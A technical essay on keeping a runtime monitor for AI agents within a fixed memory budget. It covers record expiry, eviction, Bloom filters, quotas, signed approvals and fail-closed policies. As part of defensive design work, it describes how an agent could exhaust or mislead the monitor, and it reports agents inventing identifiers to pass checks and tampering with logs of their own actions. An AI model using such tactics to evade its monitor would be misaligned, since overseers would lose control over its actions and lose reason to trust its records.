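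A builder can apply DejaVu's test by hand to rules with a small automaton. When an event returns the automaton to its starting state, the monitor can delete the record. If the automaton can never return to that state, the rule may be worth changing. For example, a rule about permissions could include an event for withdrawing a permission, which would let the monitor delete that permission's record.

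### End-of-life events

If the rule provides no such event, the monitor needs one from elsewhere. An *end-of-life event* means that an identifier will not be used again, or that any later use will refer to a new object. Examples are a process exiting, a sub-agent's run ending and an account being closed.

Reger proposes something similar for Java, with garbage events written directly into the rule's automaton. In UNSAFEITER, no violation is possible after garbage(i), so the monitor can delete the record. After garbage(c), the monitor must keep watching the iterator if the collection has already changed, and can stop otherwise. These results match those from the coenable sets, but they no longer depend on Java's garbage collector. In the rule about closing files, garbage(f) leads to a violation if f is still open.

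Reger also suggests analysing a program's code to find where objects become unreachable, and inserting the end-of-life events there. The paper does not implement this, and Reger expects it to work mainly for short-lived objects within a single method. The idea may suit an agent's tools better. If a tool creates temporary files and deletes them before it returns, its developer can have it send the end-of-life events as its last step.

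These events also prevent mistakes when a system reuses identifiers. Reger has seen this problem in logs of Java programs, where an object can have the same identity code as an earlier one. Operating systems also reuse process numbers. If the monitor misses the exit of an approved process, a new process with the same number inherits the approval. Identifying each process by both its number and its start time avoids the confusion, but the monitor still has to receive the exit event to free the memory.

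Events can also get lost, for example if a machine crashes before it can report that its processes have ended. The monitor can periodically request a list of running processes from the operating system and delete the records of any process not on it. It should keep records that are newer than the list, since a process may have started after the list was made.

### Whose word to take

An end-of-life event erases part of the monitor's memory, so an agent that can produce such events at will can erase its own history. A message from the agent that it has finished with a file is therefore not good evidence. The event should come from a component that the agent cannot control and that has direct knowledge of the object:

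| Identifier | End-of-life event | Component to trust | How the identifier can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process number | exit | operating system | a new process receives the same number |
| Sub-agent identifier | end of its run | the software that starts sub-agents | it cannot, if every sub-agent gets a new identifier |
| File path | deletion | file system | anyone with access can create a file there |
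| Payee | removal from the permitted payees | bank | the bank permits the payee again |
| Web address | none | none | the agent can visit it at any time |

Even when the file system correctly reports that a file is gone, the rule determines whether the monitor should discard its record of the path.

If a rule requires consent before the agent exports a file, the monitor should delete the record of consent when the file is deleted. Otherwise, the consent would also apply to a different file later created at the same path. But if a rule forbids the agent to email any file that has ever held personal data, the monitor must keep the record that a file held such data even after the file is deleted, because the agent could restore the file from a copy and email it.

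The safest design has the same component report that an identifier has expired and reject any later use of it. For example, a bank's payment tool could return a temporary reference for each payee it looks up, accept transfers only to those references, and cancel them all when the task ends. The monitor could then delete the task's payee records without changing any verdict, because the tool would reject transfers to the old references.

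This makes the rule slightly stricter, since the agent has to look up a regular supplier again for each new task. It also requires control over the tool, which the monitor's builder may not have. And it frees memory only between tasks.

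## Imposing a hard limit on monitor state

Some records can affect a later verdict for as long as the monitor runs, so neither garbage collection nor end-of-life events will free them. To keep the monitor within 8 GB anyway, a builder must accept either some errors or some restriction on the agent. The monitor can delete records that might still matter, store them inexactly, or have the agent carry them, or the builder can limit how many objects the agent creates.

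As with time windows, the kind of error depends on whether the record permits or prohibits an action. If the monitor loses a permission, such as a known payee, it raises a false alarm. If it loses a prohibition, such as a user's block on an email address, it misses a violation. A permission held by mistake lets a forbidden action through, and a prohibition held by mistake blocks a harmless one.

### Timeouts in the Bro network monitor

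Bro, Paxson's network monitor, originally kept each connection's record until the connection closed properly. *Operational Experiences with High-Volume Network Intrusion Detection* (Dreger, Feldmann and colleagues, 2004) describes running it on a research network in Munich with about 50,000 computers and some 75 million connections a day. Running on a six-day recording of this traffic with a memory limit of 1 GB, Bro crashed after two and a half days.

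The traffic had not increased over that time. Old records piled up because some computers never close their connections and Bro missed some of the packets that mark a connection's end. Bro kept these records by design, because Paxson had wanted to avoid any limit that an attacker could exploit.

Dreger and colleagues added inactivity timeouts, which delete a record after a set time without traffic. With a 30-minute timeout, the number of records rose and fell with the traffic instead of climbing continually. A table of computer pairs, which Bro used to detect scans, then filled the memory in just over four days. They fixed this with a 15-minute timeout on the table's entries.

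Expiring records can make a monitor miss violations, because an attacker can send half of an attack, wait for the record to expire, and then send the rest. Restarting Bro regularly, the older remedy, had the same weakness. Dreger and colleagues responded by letting each site choose its own timeouts and keep them private. Secrecy helps less with a blocking monitor, since an agent can test whether a permission has expired by trying to use it.

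A timeout can count from a record's creation, its last change or its last use. Zeek, formerly Bro, still offers all three. None of them is safe for prohibitions. For permissions, counting from the last use keeps regular suppliers on record, but also lets an agent extend a permission indefinitely by using it often enough. Counting from creation instead forces a new check at fixed intervals.

The right timeout depends on how long normal pauses last. By default, Zeek allows an hour of inactivity for SSH and FTP, whose users often pause. An agent may wait overnight for a person to answer a question, so a timeout copied from network monitoring would probably cause many false alarms.

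A timeout alone also does not limit memory. The Munich network had up to 4,000 new connections per second. If none had closed, a 30-minute timeout would have let 7.2 million records accumulate, or about 7 GB at the average size of 1 KB. The timeout was enough only because most connections closed on their own.

Dreger and colleagues also recorded a case in which attackers flooded a chat server with up to 35,000 packets per second from random addresses, and Bro ran out of memory in every configuration without a dedicated flood detector. With the detector, Bro estimated the rate of new connections to each computer. When that rate exceeded 30,000 per minute, Bro examined only one in a hundred of that computer's packets until the flood ended, and its memory stayed below 122 MB. A blocking agent monitor should not copy this method, because it would let 99 out of 100 actions through unchecked.

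The new version of Bro also saved memory by storing only 36 bytes for each connection attempt until the other side replied, instead of creating a full record of at least 240 bytes. In one two-hour recording, 21% of the connections were unanswered attempts. The change reduced the memory for connections by 51% and altered about 2% of Bro's connection summaries, nearly all of them for connections that had failed in some way. Smaller records take longer to fill a memory budget, but memory use still grows, as it does when the payee rule stores only account numbers.

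Deleting one record can make another one wrong. Bro's scan detector kept a table of computer pairs and a separate count of pairs for each computer. When a pair expired, the count still included it and was too high. Dreger and colleagues fixed this by letting rule writers attach to a table a function that Bro runs whenever an entry expires. A monitor for rules about pairs needs similar care when deleting records, because its new records start from the state of older ones.

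A fixed limit lets a monitor reserve its whole table at the start, which avoids pauses to enlarge it later. Bro used to pause for hundreds of milliseconds when it enlarged a table with hundreds of thousands of connections, long enough to lose packets. Dreger and colleagues changed Bro to move a few entries at a time.

### Eviction when somebody fills the memory

Eviction removes records only when the memory budget is full, whereas expiry removes them on a schedule. In 2004, Snort, another network monitor, deleted five random connections whenever it reached its memory limit. This limits memory reliably but makes it impossible to predict how long a given record will last.

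*Robust TCP Stream Reassembly In the Presence of Adversaries* (Dharmapurikar and Paxson, 2005) analyses eviction when an attacker fills the memory on purpose. The device it describes sits on a network link and stops attacks, much as a blocking monitor sits between an agent and its tools. The device has to read each connection's packets in order, so it holds any packet that arrives early until the missing ones arrive. An attacker can open many connections, leave a gap in each, and fill the device's buffer with packets that it cannot read yet.

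Ordinary traffic needs little buffer space, peaking at 560 KB in seven recordings from five sites. Dharmapurikar and Paxson could therefore set strict limits with little effect on legitimate users. Each connection may hold 25 KB, which was enough in almost 95% of cases, and each outside computer may have only one connection with a gap. If the buffer still fills up, the device evicts a random 2 KB page. The choice is random because attackers could protect their own pages if the order were predictable. Most evictions then hit the attacker, who owns most of the pages.

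The harm from evicting a packet depends on whether the device has already forwarded it. The device can drop a packet it is still holding, and the sender will send it again. If the device has already forwarded the packet, it must cut the connection, because the receiver could otherwise assemble unchecked data. The device therefore holds back the first two early packets of each connection. At least 85% of the gaps in the recordings involved fewer than three packets, so most evictions only slow a connection down.

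Dharmapurikar and Paxson measure collateral damage as the number of legitimate connections that the device cuts per second. While each attacking connection holds at least three pages, the number of legitimate pages evicted per second is approximately:

e ≈ r × C² × L ÷ M²

- r is the rate at which each attacking connection sends data.
- C is the number of attacking connections, each from a different computer.
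- L is the memory that legitimate connections occupy.
- M is the total memory of the buffer.

At most 15% of these evictions cut a connection. Doubling the number of attackers quadruples the damage, and doubling the memory cuts it to a quarter. If the buffer is 512 MB and legitimate traffic uses little of it, fewer than 20,000 attacking computers do no damage. Dharmapurikar and Paxson say an attacker would need more than 100,000 computers, each sending 10 megabits per second, to cut 100 legitimate connections per second, though their formula gives about 71,000. These figures come from a model based on recorded traffic, not from a trial attack.

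The limit of one gap per computer works because an attacker has to take over another computer to get around it. But an agent can get a new identity just by starting a sub-agent, so each agent has to share one limit with all its sub-agents.

Random eviction is also less useful against an agent. A network attacker is set back when the device evicts the attacker's own pages, but an agent may benefit when the monitor evicts a record that forbids one of its actions. Choosing records at random only delays that eviction. If the monitor has room for 40 million records and the agent introduces 500 new identifiers per second, then once the monitor is full, any given record has a 37% chance of surviving the next 22 hours and a 1% chance of surviving a little over four days.

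The idea of making evictions force a retry carries over better. Suppose a monitor for UNSAFEITER evicts the record for (c1,i1) after c1 has changed. In the basic algorithm, the next call to next(i1) creates a new record that cannot lead to a violation, so the monitor misses the error. A safer monitor would refuse any call on an iterator without a record. Every legitimate iterator gets a record when the program creates it, so a missing record means an eviction. The program can then make a new iterator and start again, losing only some time.

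This does not work if most objects without a record are harmless. For example, a monitor enforcing a rule against emailing any file that has ever held personal data would have to refuse nearly every attachment. It can merge records instead of deleting them, such as by replacing the records of all files in a folder with one record for the folder. The agent then cannot email anything from that folder, which causes false alarms but no missed violations. The folders must come from a fixed list, and if the agent copies a file out of a marked folder, the monitor must mark the destination too.

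### Approximate sets

Many monitors only need to check whether an identifier belongs to a set, such as the set of known payees. A *Bloom filter*, which Burton Bloom proposed in 1970, stores a set in a fixed amount of memory but sometimes gives a wrong answer. Zeek has built-in functions for Bloom filters.

The filter is a row of m bits, all 0 at the start. To add an identifier, the monitor applies k different hash functions to it. Each one gives a position in the row, and the monitor sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an identifier, it checks the same k positions. If any of the bits is 0, the identifier is certainly not in the set. If all of them are 1, it probably is, but other identifiers may have set those bits between them. With n identifiers in the filter, the chance of this error is approximately:

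(1 − e^(−kn/m))ᵏ

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. For an error rate of 1%, the best choice is about 9.6 bits per identifier and seven hash functions. A filter for a million identifiers then takes 1.2 MB, however long the identifiers are. If more identifiers enter the same filter, its size stays the same but its error rate rises:

| Identifiers in the 1.2 MB filter | Chance that an absent identifier appears present |
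|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% |
| 2 million | 16% |
| 3 million | 44% |
| 5 million | 83% |
| 10 million | 99.5% |

A Bloom filter never loses a record, but it can report one that was never added. This error admits an unapproved action if the filter holds approvals, and blocks a legitimate action if it holds revocations. Bloom filters are therefore safer for prohibitions, while expiry and eviction, which lose records, are safer for permissions.

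The payee rule is on the wrong side of this division. If the agent looks up five million payees and the monitor stores them in the filter above, the monitor will allow about five out of six transfers to unknown accounts. It will not run out of memory or report a fault, even though the rule has almost stopped working. The filter limits memory use, but the error rate now rises as the agent creates more objects.

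A builder can prevent this by no longer adding payees to the filter once it reaches its planned capacity, when about 52% of its bits are 1. The monitor then treats new payees as unknown and blocks transfers to them. It raises false alarms instead of missing violations, although the 1% error rate remains.

Even a 1% false-positive rate may be too high if the agent can choose identifiers. An agent that can give a file any name needs about 100 attempts on average to find one that the filter wrongly accepts. The hash functions should depend on a secret key so that the agent cannot search for such a name in advance. The monitor should also raise an alarm after repeated refusals.

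For permissions, an exact set is usually the better choice. An exact set of a million 64-bit account numbers takes at least 5.7 MB in theory, so the filter saves about 4.5 MB. That saving doesn't justify allowing one in every hundred transfers to unknown accounts. Each tenfold reduction in the error rate adds 4.8 bits per identifier, so at one error in a billion, the filter takes 5.4 MB, almost as much as the exact set.

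A Bloom filter is more useful in front of a complete list on disk, such as a list of revoked permissions. A "no" from the filter is always correct, so the monitor can skip the disk. After a "yes", the monitor checks the disk, so a false "yes" delays a legitimate action by a few milliseconds instead of blocking it. The disk still fills up eventually, but one terabyte holds five billion 200-byte records, enough for 116 days at 500 new identifiers per second.

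An ordinary Bloom filter cannot delete individual identifiers, because several may share a bit. To let old entries expire, a monitor can start a new filter every day, check today's and yesterday's, and discard anything older. Entries then last between one and two days, and the error rate roughly doubles.

### Quotas on what the agent creates

A quota restricts the agent and leaves the monitor's verdicts exact. It can stop legitimate work, but it cannot make the monitor miss a violation. It limits monitor state only if it counts whatever makes that state grow, but most agent software counts how many objects exist at once.

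*EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain et al., 2026) presents an open-source framework for agents based on small language models. By default, the framework runs at most five sub-agents in parallel, nests them at most three levels deep, retries a failed one twice and cleans up each one when it finishes. The listed settings don't include a limit on the total number of sub-agents it may create.

Claude Code has a similar gap. According to Anthropic, it runs up to 20 sub-agents at once by default, in up to three layers, but a session can start any number in total. The limit of 20 is not checked when a finished sub-agent resumes and takes a slot, and it does not apply in sessions that use a setting called ultracode.

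When the limit on children applies to each parent separately, the possible number of sub-agents multiplies with each level of nesting. The agent framework OpenClaw allows five active children per agent and five levels of nesting by default. If every agent used its full allowance, there could be 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 sub-agents at once. A builder who considered only the five-child limit would badly underestimate how many records the monitor might have to hold.

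A quota on live objects can still allow an unlimited number of identifiers over time. An agent that runs five sub-agents at once, each for ten seconds, can go through 43,200 a day. That is harmless at 200 bytes per record, because the records would take two and a half years to fill 8 GB. Files are a bigger problem, since an agent limited to 10,000 files may be able to create and delete 500 per second. That produces 43 million paths a day, and if the monitor has to keep a record for each, they take up 8.6 GB without the agent breaking its quota. The usual Linux limits on files and processes have the same weakness, because they stop counting files once they are gone and processes once they have ended.

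| What the quota counts | Example | Does it limit monitor state? |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that exist at once | 20 running sub-agents | Only if the monitor can delete each record when its object ends |
| All identifiers ever introduced | 10,000 file paths over the monitor's lifetime | Yes |
| New identifiers in a period | 40 million per day | Only if records also expire |
| Tool calls | 50 lookups | Only if each call can return a limited number of objects |

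A live quota is enough for rules about sub-agents if the software that starts them reports when each one ends. It is also enough for the rule that an agent may write only to open files, since the monitor can delete the record when the file closes. The payee rule and a rule about files that ever held personal data need a limit on total identifiers instead. If that limit renews for each task, the monitor must also be able to discard the old task's records, or its memory will grow with the number of tasks.

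*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes contracts that set cumulative budgets for each agent's tokens, tool calls, iterations, running time or costs. A program outside the agent adds up the use after every action and stops the agent when it has exhausted any of these budgets, without needing the agent's cooperation.

The contracts also solve the problem of new identities. When an agent delegates work, the budgets of its sub-agents must together fit within its own. Suppose an agent may create 10,000 files and starts 20 sub-agents. Ye and Tan's rule keeps the total at 10,000 however the agent divides the work, whereas giving each sub-agent a new allowance of 10,000 would raise the total to 210,000, including the agent's own.

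Their contracts do not count identifiers, but a builder can derive a limit from the number of calls. If an agent may make 50 lookups and each returns at most 1,000 payees, the monitor needs at most 50,000 records, or 10 MB. Adding "new identifiers" as another budget would be simpler.

Ye and Tan point out that their monitor gets the token count for a model call only after the call ends. In one test, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. A budget for identifiers can avoid such overruns, because a lookup tool can count its results and shorten the list before returning it.

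In their experiments on 70 programming problems, agents with budgets used an average of 3,461 tokens and solved 52.9% of the problems, while agents without budgets used 34,606 tokens and solved 60.0%. The difference in success was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The budgeted agents also had at most three rounds of revision instead of six and could see how much budget remained, so the experiment does not show which limit mattered most.

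A quota on monitor state can be far larger than these budgets. A sensible starting point is the largest number of identifiers that ordinary tasks introduce, multiplied by a safety margin. If the monitor can't store that many, the rule or the monitor has to change, because a quota small enough to fit would stop normal work.

### Approvals that travel with the request

A monitor can also avoid storing permissions by giving them to the agent in a form the agent cannot forge. Internet servers use this method against *SYN floods*. A TCP connection starts with a request from the client, a reply from the server and a confirmation from the client. In a SYN flood, an attacker sends huge numbers of requests but never sends the confirmations, so the server's table of unfinished connections fills up.

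With *SYN cookies*, the server stores nothing after the request. It computes a number from the client's address, other details of the connection, the approximate time and a secret key, and uses it as the starting sequence number in its reply. To connect, the client must send back that number plus one. The server then repeats the calculation and creates the connection's record if the result matches. A sender using a false address never receives the reply and cannot guess the number.

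A signed approval for the payee rule works in much the same way:

1. When a lookup returns a payee, the monitor writes a short approval that contains the account number, the current task and an expiry time. It signs the approval with a secret key.
2. The agent, or the software around it, stores the approval and includes it with the transfer.
3. The monitor checks the signature, the account number, the task and the time. If they are all correct, it allows the transfer.

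The monitor needs to store only the key, no matter how many payees the agent looks up. If the agent loses an approval, the monitor raises a false alarm and the agent has to repeat the lookup. Anyone who obtains the key can forge approvals for any account, so the agent must not have access to it.

The approvals still take up space. At 100 bytes each, approvals for 10,000 payees would add 1 MB to the text the model has to read, so the software around the model should keep them in ordinary storage and attach the right one to each transfer. This storage does not have to be trustworthy, because any change to an approval invalidates its signature. If the storage fills up, the agent can no longer make new payments, but the monitor keeps working.

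Signed approvals solve the memory problem only for permissions, because an agent has no reason to present a record that forbids its own action. The monitor has to store prohibitions itself or rely on a component that the agent cannot bypass, such as a file system that stores a "personal data" label with each file.

Choosing when an approval expires involves the same trade-off as choosing a timeout. A long-lived approval may remain valid after circumstances have changed, while a short-lived one makes the agent repeat its lookups. For payees, an approval that lasts for one task is probably a good compromise.

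If an approval should cover only one action, such as a single payment that a user has confirmed, the monitor must store which approvals the agent has used, because their signatures remain valid after the first use. It can delete these records once the approvals expire. At 500 payments per second and 16 bytes per approval, the records take up 4.8 MB if approvals last ten minutes, and 691 MB if they last a day. An approval should also name the agent or task it belongs to. Otherwise, one agent could pass it to another.

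Revocation also needs memory, because the monitor has to list each revoked approval until it expires. The list should stay short if only users can revoke approvals, because the agent cannot make it grow. Where many revocations are likely, the monitor can put a version number in every approval and accept only the current version. Raising the number cancels all the old approvals at once and takes no extra memory, but the agent has to renew any that were still valid.

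A Bloom filter works for the lists of used and revoked approvals because both record approvals to reject. Its false positives would block some valid approvals, but the agent could ask for new ones.

### Safe choices for each type of rule

The table assumes that the rule has no feature, such as a time window, that would let the monitor check it exactly in bounded memory. It also assumes that the monitor blocks the agent when it cannot give a verdict.

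| Type of rule | Example | Safe choice | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A past event permits an action, and the agent can easily repeat it | Pay only payees from a lookup | Expiry, eviction or signed approvals | Repeated lookups |
| A past event permits an action, but repeating it takes a person's time | Export a file only with consent | Signed approvals with an expiry time and a revocation list | Some consents expire too early |
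| A past event permits one action only | One payment per confirmation | Short-lived signed approvals and a list of used ones | Memory for the list, which depends on the payment rate and the approvals' lifetime |
| A past event forbids an action permanently | Never write to a blocked address | An exact list with a quota on new entries, or a Bloom filter with a list on disk | Blocked work at the quota, or slower checks and disk space |
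| A mark on an object forbids an action permanently | Never email a file that held personal data | Records merged by folder, or labels in a trusted file system | False alarms for other files in the folder |
| An object must be in the right state | Never use an iterator after its collection has changed | A quota on live objects, and refusal of objects without a record | Operations that start again |
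| The agent must finish something by a deadline | Close each file within an hour | A quota on open files, with no eviction | The agent waits before it can open more files |
| Two kinds of object can combine freely | Both client and resource need authentication | Separate tables for each kind, with a quota on both | Blocked work at the quota |

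## Setting and testing what happens at the limit

A monitor with a generous state budget can still run out of memory, and it can also take too long to answer. Its builder therefore has to decide in advance what happens to an action that has no verdict. For slow answers, the builder sets a *decision deadline*, the longest time an action may wait for the monitor. If the deadline passes or the monitor stops working, the software holding back the action applies a fixed response:

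| Response | What happens to the action | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | It runs unchecked | The monitor can miss a violation |
| Record for later review | It runs, and a log keeps the evidence | Somebody finds the damage afterwards |
| Block only high-risk actions | A file read proceeds, a payment does not | A harmful action in the wrong group gets through |
| Block | It does not run, but the agent continues | Work stalls, and the agent may keep trying |
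| Stop the agent | It does not run, and the agent's run ends | Work may stay half finished |

A monitor that has run out of memory can still decide some actions from its existing records, which remain correct. Under the payee rule, it can keep allowing transfers to stored payees and block the rest. It should also reserve some memory for prohibitions, because losing a prohibition is more dangerous than losing a permission. If that reserve has no room for a newly blocked email address, the monitor should hold back all email.

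To block only high-risk actions, the builder can group the agent's tools by risk. The list of tools is short and fixed, so this needs no record for each object. But a harmless-looking tool can have harmful effects. Grasso's *Introducing Prempti* describes a program that checks a coding agent's tool calls before they run. If the agent compiles a program and starts it, Prempti receives those two commands but cannot observe what the new program does. Any tool that can run code therefore belongs in the high-risk group.

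### When a stoppage is the smaller loss

If the monitor fails closed, an agent that exhausts the monitor's memory stops its own work instead of evading the rule. As a rough example, suppose a forbidden payment costs 20,000 euros and blocking all payments during a ten-minute outage costs 100 euros. Blocking then costs less on average if the chance of a forbidden payment during the outage is above 0.5%.

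If one proposed payment in 10,000 is forbidden and the outage is an accident, the chance that failing open lets a forbidden payment through is only about 0.1%. Failing open would then cost 20 euros on average, which looks like a better choice than blocking. If somebody caused the outage to make a forbidden payment, the chance is close to 100%. With these figures, blocking is the better policy if at least one outage in 250 is deliberate.

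Blocking is the wrong choice if the action would prevent harm, such as revoking a stolen password or shutting down an overheating machine. It can also interrupt a task at a bad moment, for example after an agent has taken a database offline for repair. A builder can prepare a short list of emergency actions that the agent may always take, such as undoing its last change or calling a person. The monitor must be able to check these actions without stored state, or they will also fail when it reaches its memory limit.

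If several agents share a monitor, one agent's flood of new objects can stop them all. Giving each agent its own part of the state budget, which it shares with its sub-agents, limits the stoppage to the agent that caused it.

Blocked agents may also keep trying. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing rules for agents. In one, an enforcement system stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents invented user identifiers to get past identity checks and tried others when those failed. The study covered only two models, both much weaker than today's best, and the finding has the review's lowest certainty rating.

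An invented identifier still counts as a new object, so if the monitor creates a record for each refused attempt, blocking the agent can make the monitor run out of memory sooner. For rules about completed actions, the monitor can log refused attempts to disk instead. It should also report to the agent that capacity is short and that retrying won't help, then end the run after, say, 20 refusals in a row.

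### The guarantee that failing open breaks

AgenticRV, the system that *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* presents, connects several monitors to one agent, and its users set a deadline for each monitor and a policy for failures. The paper proves that no sequence of completed actions can break the rule if four conditions hold:

1. Every action that has an effect passes through a point where the system can hold it back.
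2. The system handles checks and actions one at a time, so each check takes account of everything that has already happened.
3. A monitor whose answer the system must wait for rejects every action that would break the rule.
4. A rejection or a failure of the monitor blocks the action, and the software at the control point carries out the block.

The proof goes through the completed actions one by one. At the start, no action has completed, so the rule hasn't been broken. If the system blocks an action, the history of completed actions stays the same. If it releases one, conditions 3 and 4 together ensure that the action was allowed, so the longer history still follows the rule.

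An overloaded monitor that fails open violates condition 4. The system releases an action without a verdict, and the proof does not rule out that the action was forbidden.

Eviction can violate condition 3 instead. A monitor that has deleted a record it needed may approve a forbidden action promptly and without any sign of trouble. A fail-closed setting does not help, because the monitor has not failed in any way that other software could detect. AgenticRV addresses a similar problem by marking a monitor as *desynchronised* when some events never reach it, instead of silently relying on the monitor's outdated state. A builder could use the same mark for a monitor that has evicted records.

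Trying to relieve an overloaded monitor can also violate condition 2. If the monitor checks two payments in parallel, both may pass using a confirmation that covers only one. Checking an action and releasing it must be a single step that no other action can interrupt.

A brief shortage can stop the agent permanently if the monitor counts attempts as violations. If a rule says the agent must never *request* an unapproved action, the first such request breaks the rule permanently, even if the system blocks it. A monitor that blocks whenever its rule is violated will then reject every later request. AgenticRV's tests used monitors that check only whether the current request is acceptable given the relevant history. One of these monitors rejected a report containing a secret and then allowed a harmless one.

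### What existing monitors do when they fail

When the Bro monitor got stuck, a simpler program replaced it. The *Crash attacks* section of Paxson's Bro paper describes a watchdog timer that goes off every T seconds and checks whether Bro is still processing the same packet as T seconds earlier. If it is, the watchdog logs the fault, saves a copy of Bro's memory for analysis and ends the process. The script that runs Bro then starts tcpdump, a plain traffic recorder. The site loses real-time detection but keeps the traffic for later review, except for what passes in the short gap before tcpdump starts.

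The watchdog can take almost 2T to act. If Bro gets stuck just after a check, the packet is new at the next check, so the watchdog acts only at the one after that. If an agent monitor used this method with T set to five seconds and failed open, an agent making two calls per second could take about 20 unchecked actions. The watchdog also does not detect a monitor that finishes every packet but falls further and further behind. A deadline for each action covers both cases. An agent monitor can also avoid the recording gap if the tools log each action before they run it.

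Falco, an open-source security monitor, watches the system calls that programs make to the operating system. It receives these calls as events through fixed-size buffers and loses events when a buffer is full. Falco checks for losses every second, and its *Actions For Dropped System Call Events* lists four responses: ignore the loss, log it, send an alert, or exit. Lost events can leave Falco with incorrect information about which processes and files are in use, and rules that depend on this information may then work incorrectly.

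None of the four responses stops the monitored programs. Even "exit" ends only Falco, and the programs keep running unmonitored. An agent monitor could use "exit" safely only if the agent's tools stop working when the monitor is not running.

The response is worth setting explicitly instead of leaving it at a default. With the settings in a configuration file from an older version, Falco logs and alerts only when it loses more than 10% of events within a second, and it sends at most about one message every 30 seconds. At that threshold, a server with about 93,000 events per second, like the one in an example from Falco's advice on lost events, could lose 9,000 events every second without a message.

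The same advice treats losses of 1 to 2% as acceptable on a few of the busiest servers. That may be reasonable for a tool that looks for suspicious activity across many machines. But a monitor that checks a per-object rule can miss a violation if it loses a single event, such as one that revoked a permission.

Falco also stores a table of running threads, the separate strands of work within a process, and loses events when this table is full. Datadog's *Falco*, a guide to collecting Falco's measurements, lists a counter for these losses, along with the number of threads in the table, how many Falco has added and removed, and how many lookups have failed. An agent monitor should report the same figures for its own records. If additions keep outpacing removals, the monitor is approaching its limit, and a rise in failed lookups suggests that it has lost records it needs. Operators should chart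 these figures alongside the table's size limit, taken from the configuration of the version they run.

According to Falco's *Changelog*, version 0.42.0 of October 2025 added settings for how often Falco clears old threads from the table and how old a thread must be before Falco clears it. The release also fixed a bug in handling several responses to lost events at once. Before the fix, an operator who had asked for both a log entry and an alert may therefore not have received both.

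Linux's audit system, which records security-relevant events, has a much stricter option. Debian's *AUDITCTL(8)* gives a default limit of 64 audit records waiting for processing. When the queue is full, the kernel (the core of the operating system) waits up to 60 seconds by default for space. ManKier's *audit_set_failure* describes the setting that determines what the kernel does if there is still no space. At 0 it skips the record silently, at 1 (the default) it writes the record to the system log, and at 2 it halts the whole machine.

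Halting the machine ensures that nothing happens without a record, but it also stops everyone else's work and would let an agent bring down the machine by generating enough audit events. Grubb (2013), in *What constitutes -f failure?*, explains that the setting covers only failures in the kernel, such as a full queue or a lack of memory. The separate program that receives the records has its own error settings, so an administrator who wants the machine to stop in every case has to configure both.

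Claude Code's hooks fail open by default. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, a hook blocks a tool call by exiting with code 2. Any other nonzero code is a non-blocking error, so the call goes ahead if the hook runs out of memory and crashes. Newer versions have an onFailure setting that can make a failed hook block the call. In older versions, a user can wrap the check in a small program that returns code 2 whenever the check fails. The wrapper doesn't help if the machine has reached its process limit and cannot start it.

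DefenseClaw, a monitor for coding agents, has hooks that get each decision from a separate program, the gateway. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes one setting for when the gateway returns an unusable answer and another for when it is unreachable or reports an internal error. Both let actions through by default, because Cisco considers disabling a developer's tool during every gateway restart worse than a brief gap in monitoring. Cisco recommends blocking in both cases only for regulated systems that serve several customers.

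For "strict" systems with a single customer, Cisco recommends blocking when the gateway gives an unusable answer but not when it is unreachable. If the gateway runs out of memory and crashes, the hooks can't reach it, so the agent continues without checks. DefenseClaw also has an older setting for each type of agent, which defaults to "closed". Users can still edit this setting, but the hooks ignore it, so someone who reads only the configuration file could believe that DefenseClaw blocks when it does not.

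### Restarting without the old records

If a monitor restarts with empty state, it still responds on time, so neither a deadline nor a fail-closed setting will reveal that it has lost its record of all approvals and revocations. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* warns against resetting a monitor after each rejected request because of the same loss.

In one of its tests, the rule was that an agent could send a report about an incident only after approval for that incident. When the researcher withheld the approval events from the monitor, the monitor blocked all six unsafe reports but also both legitimate ones. A monitor that lost its record of approvals in a restart would also block legitimate reports.

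Lost revocations are more dangerous. If the agent carries signed approvals, they survive the restart, but the monitor's list of revoked approvals may not. An approval that the user has revoked would then work again.

The most reliable remedy is to save the monitor's records regularly and keep a log of events. Suppose the monitor saves a snapshot every ten minutes, along with the number of the last event it covers. After a crash, it loads the snapshot and processes the later events from the log. At 500 events per second, that is at most 300,000 events, which take 30 seconds at 0.1 milliseconds each. Without a snapshot, rebuilding the state from a log of 40 million events would take 67 minutes. The monitor should also keep the old snapshot until the new one is complete, in case it crashes while saving.

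Keeping the log takes little time. In AgenticRV's measurements, logging added less than 0.1 milliseconds to each operation, even when the system passed each record to the operating system immediately. The system did not wait for the operating system to write the record to disk, so a power failure could still erase the latest events. The agent must not be able to change the log, because METR found that some agents tampered with the records of their own actions.

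The log may end with an attempt and no result. If the monitor crashed during a payment, the log doesn't show whether the money went out. The monitor should treat the confirmation for that payment as used until the bank's records show whether the payment went through, because the agent could otherwise pay twice.

If the monitor crashed because its memory was full, restoring its full state may make it crash again. It can avoid this by discarding useless records as it loads them or by starting with a larger memory budget. If neither is possible, the agent has to stay stopped until somebody frees some space.

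If there is no snapshot or log, the monitor should treat the state of every older object as unknown and block actions that depend on it. How long this lasts depends on the rule:

- For the rule that an agent may write only to open files, the next open or close event for a file settles that file's state.
- For a rule with a 24-hour window, the monitor knows everything it needs after observing all events for 24 hours.
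- For a permanent prohibition, new events cannot show what the user prohibited before the crash, so the monitor needs a list from a trusted source.

### Measuring memory and time before deployment

Published figures are of limited use for sizing a monitor. Dantas and colleagues compared the reported overhead of six enforcement systems and found no figure for five of them. The sixth, AgentSpec, reportedly evaluates a rule within milliseconds. None of the studies in the survey measured how much longer a whole task took with enforcement.

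The more recent AgenticRV does include measurements. A tool call took 0.30 milliseconds with no monitors attached, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight. But these monitors returned an answer immediately, so the figures cover only the software around them.

Builders therefore have to run their own tests, which they can do by sending artificial events to a separate copy of the monitor, without an agent or real accounts.

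The first test measures memory while the number of distinct identifiers grows. The following figures are invented for illustration:

| Distinct identifiers | Memory |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MB |
| 200,000 | 160 MB |
| 400,000 | 200 MB |
| 800,000 | 280 MB |

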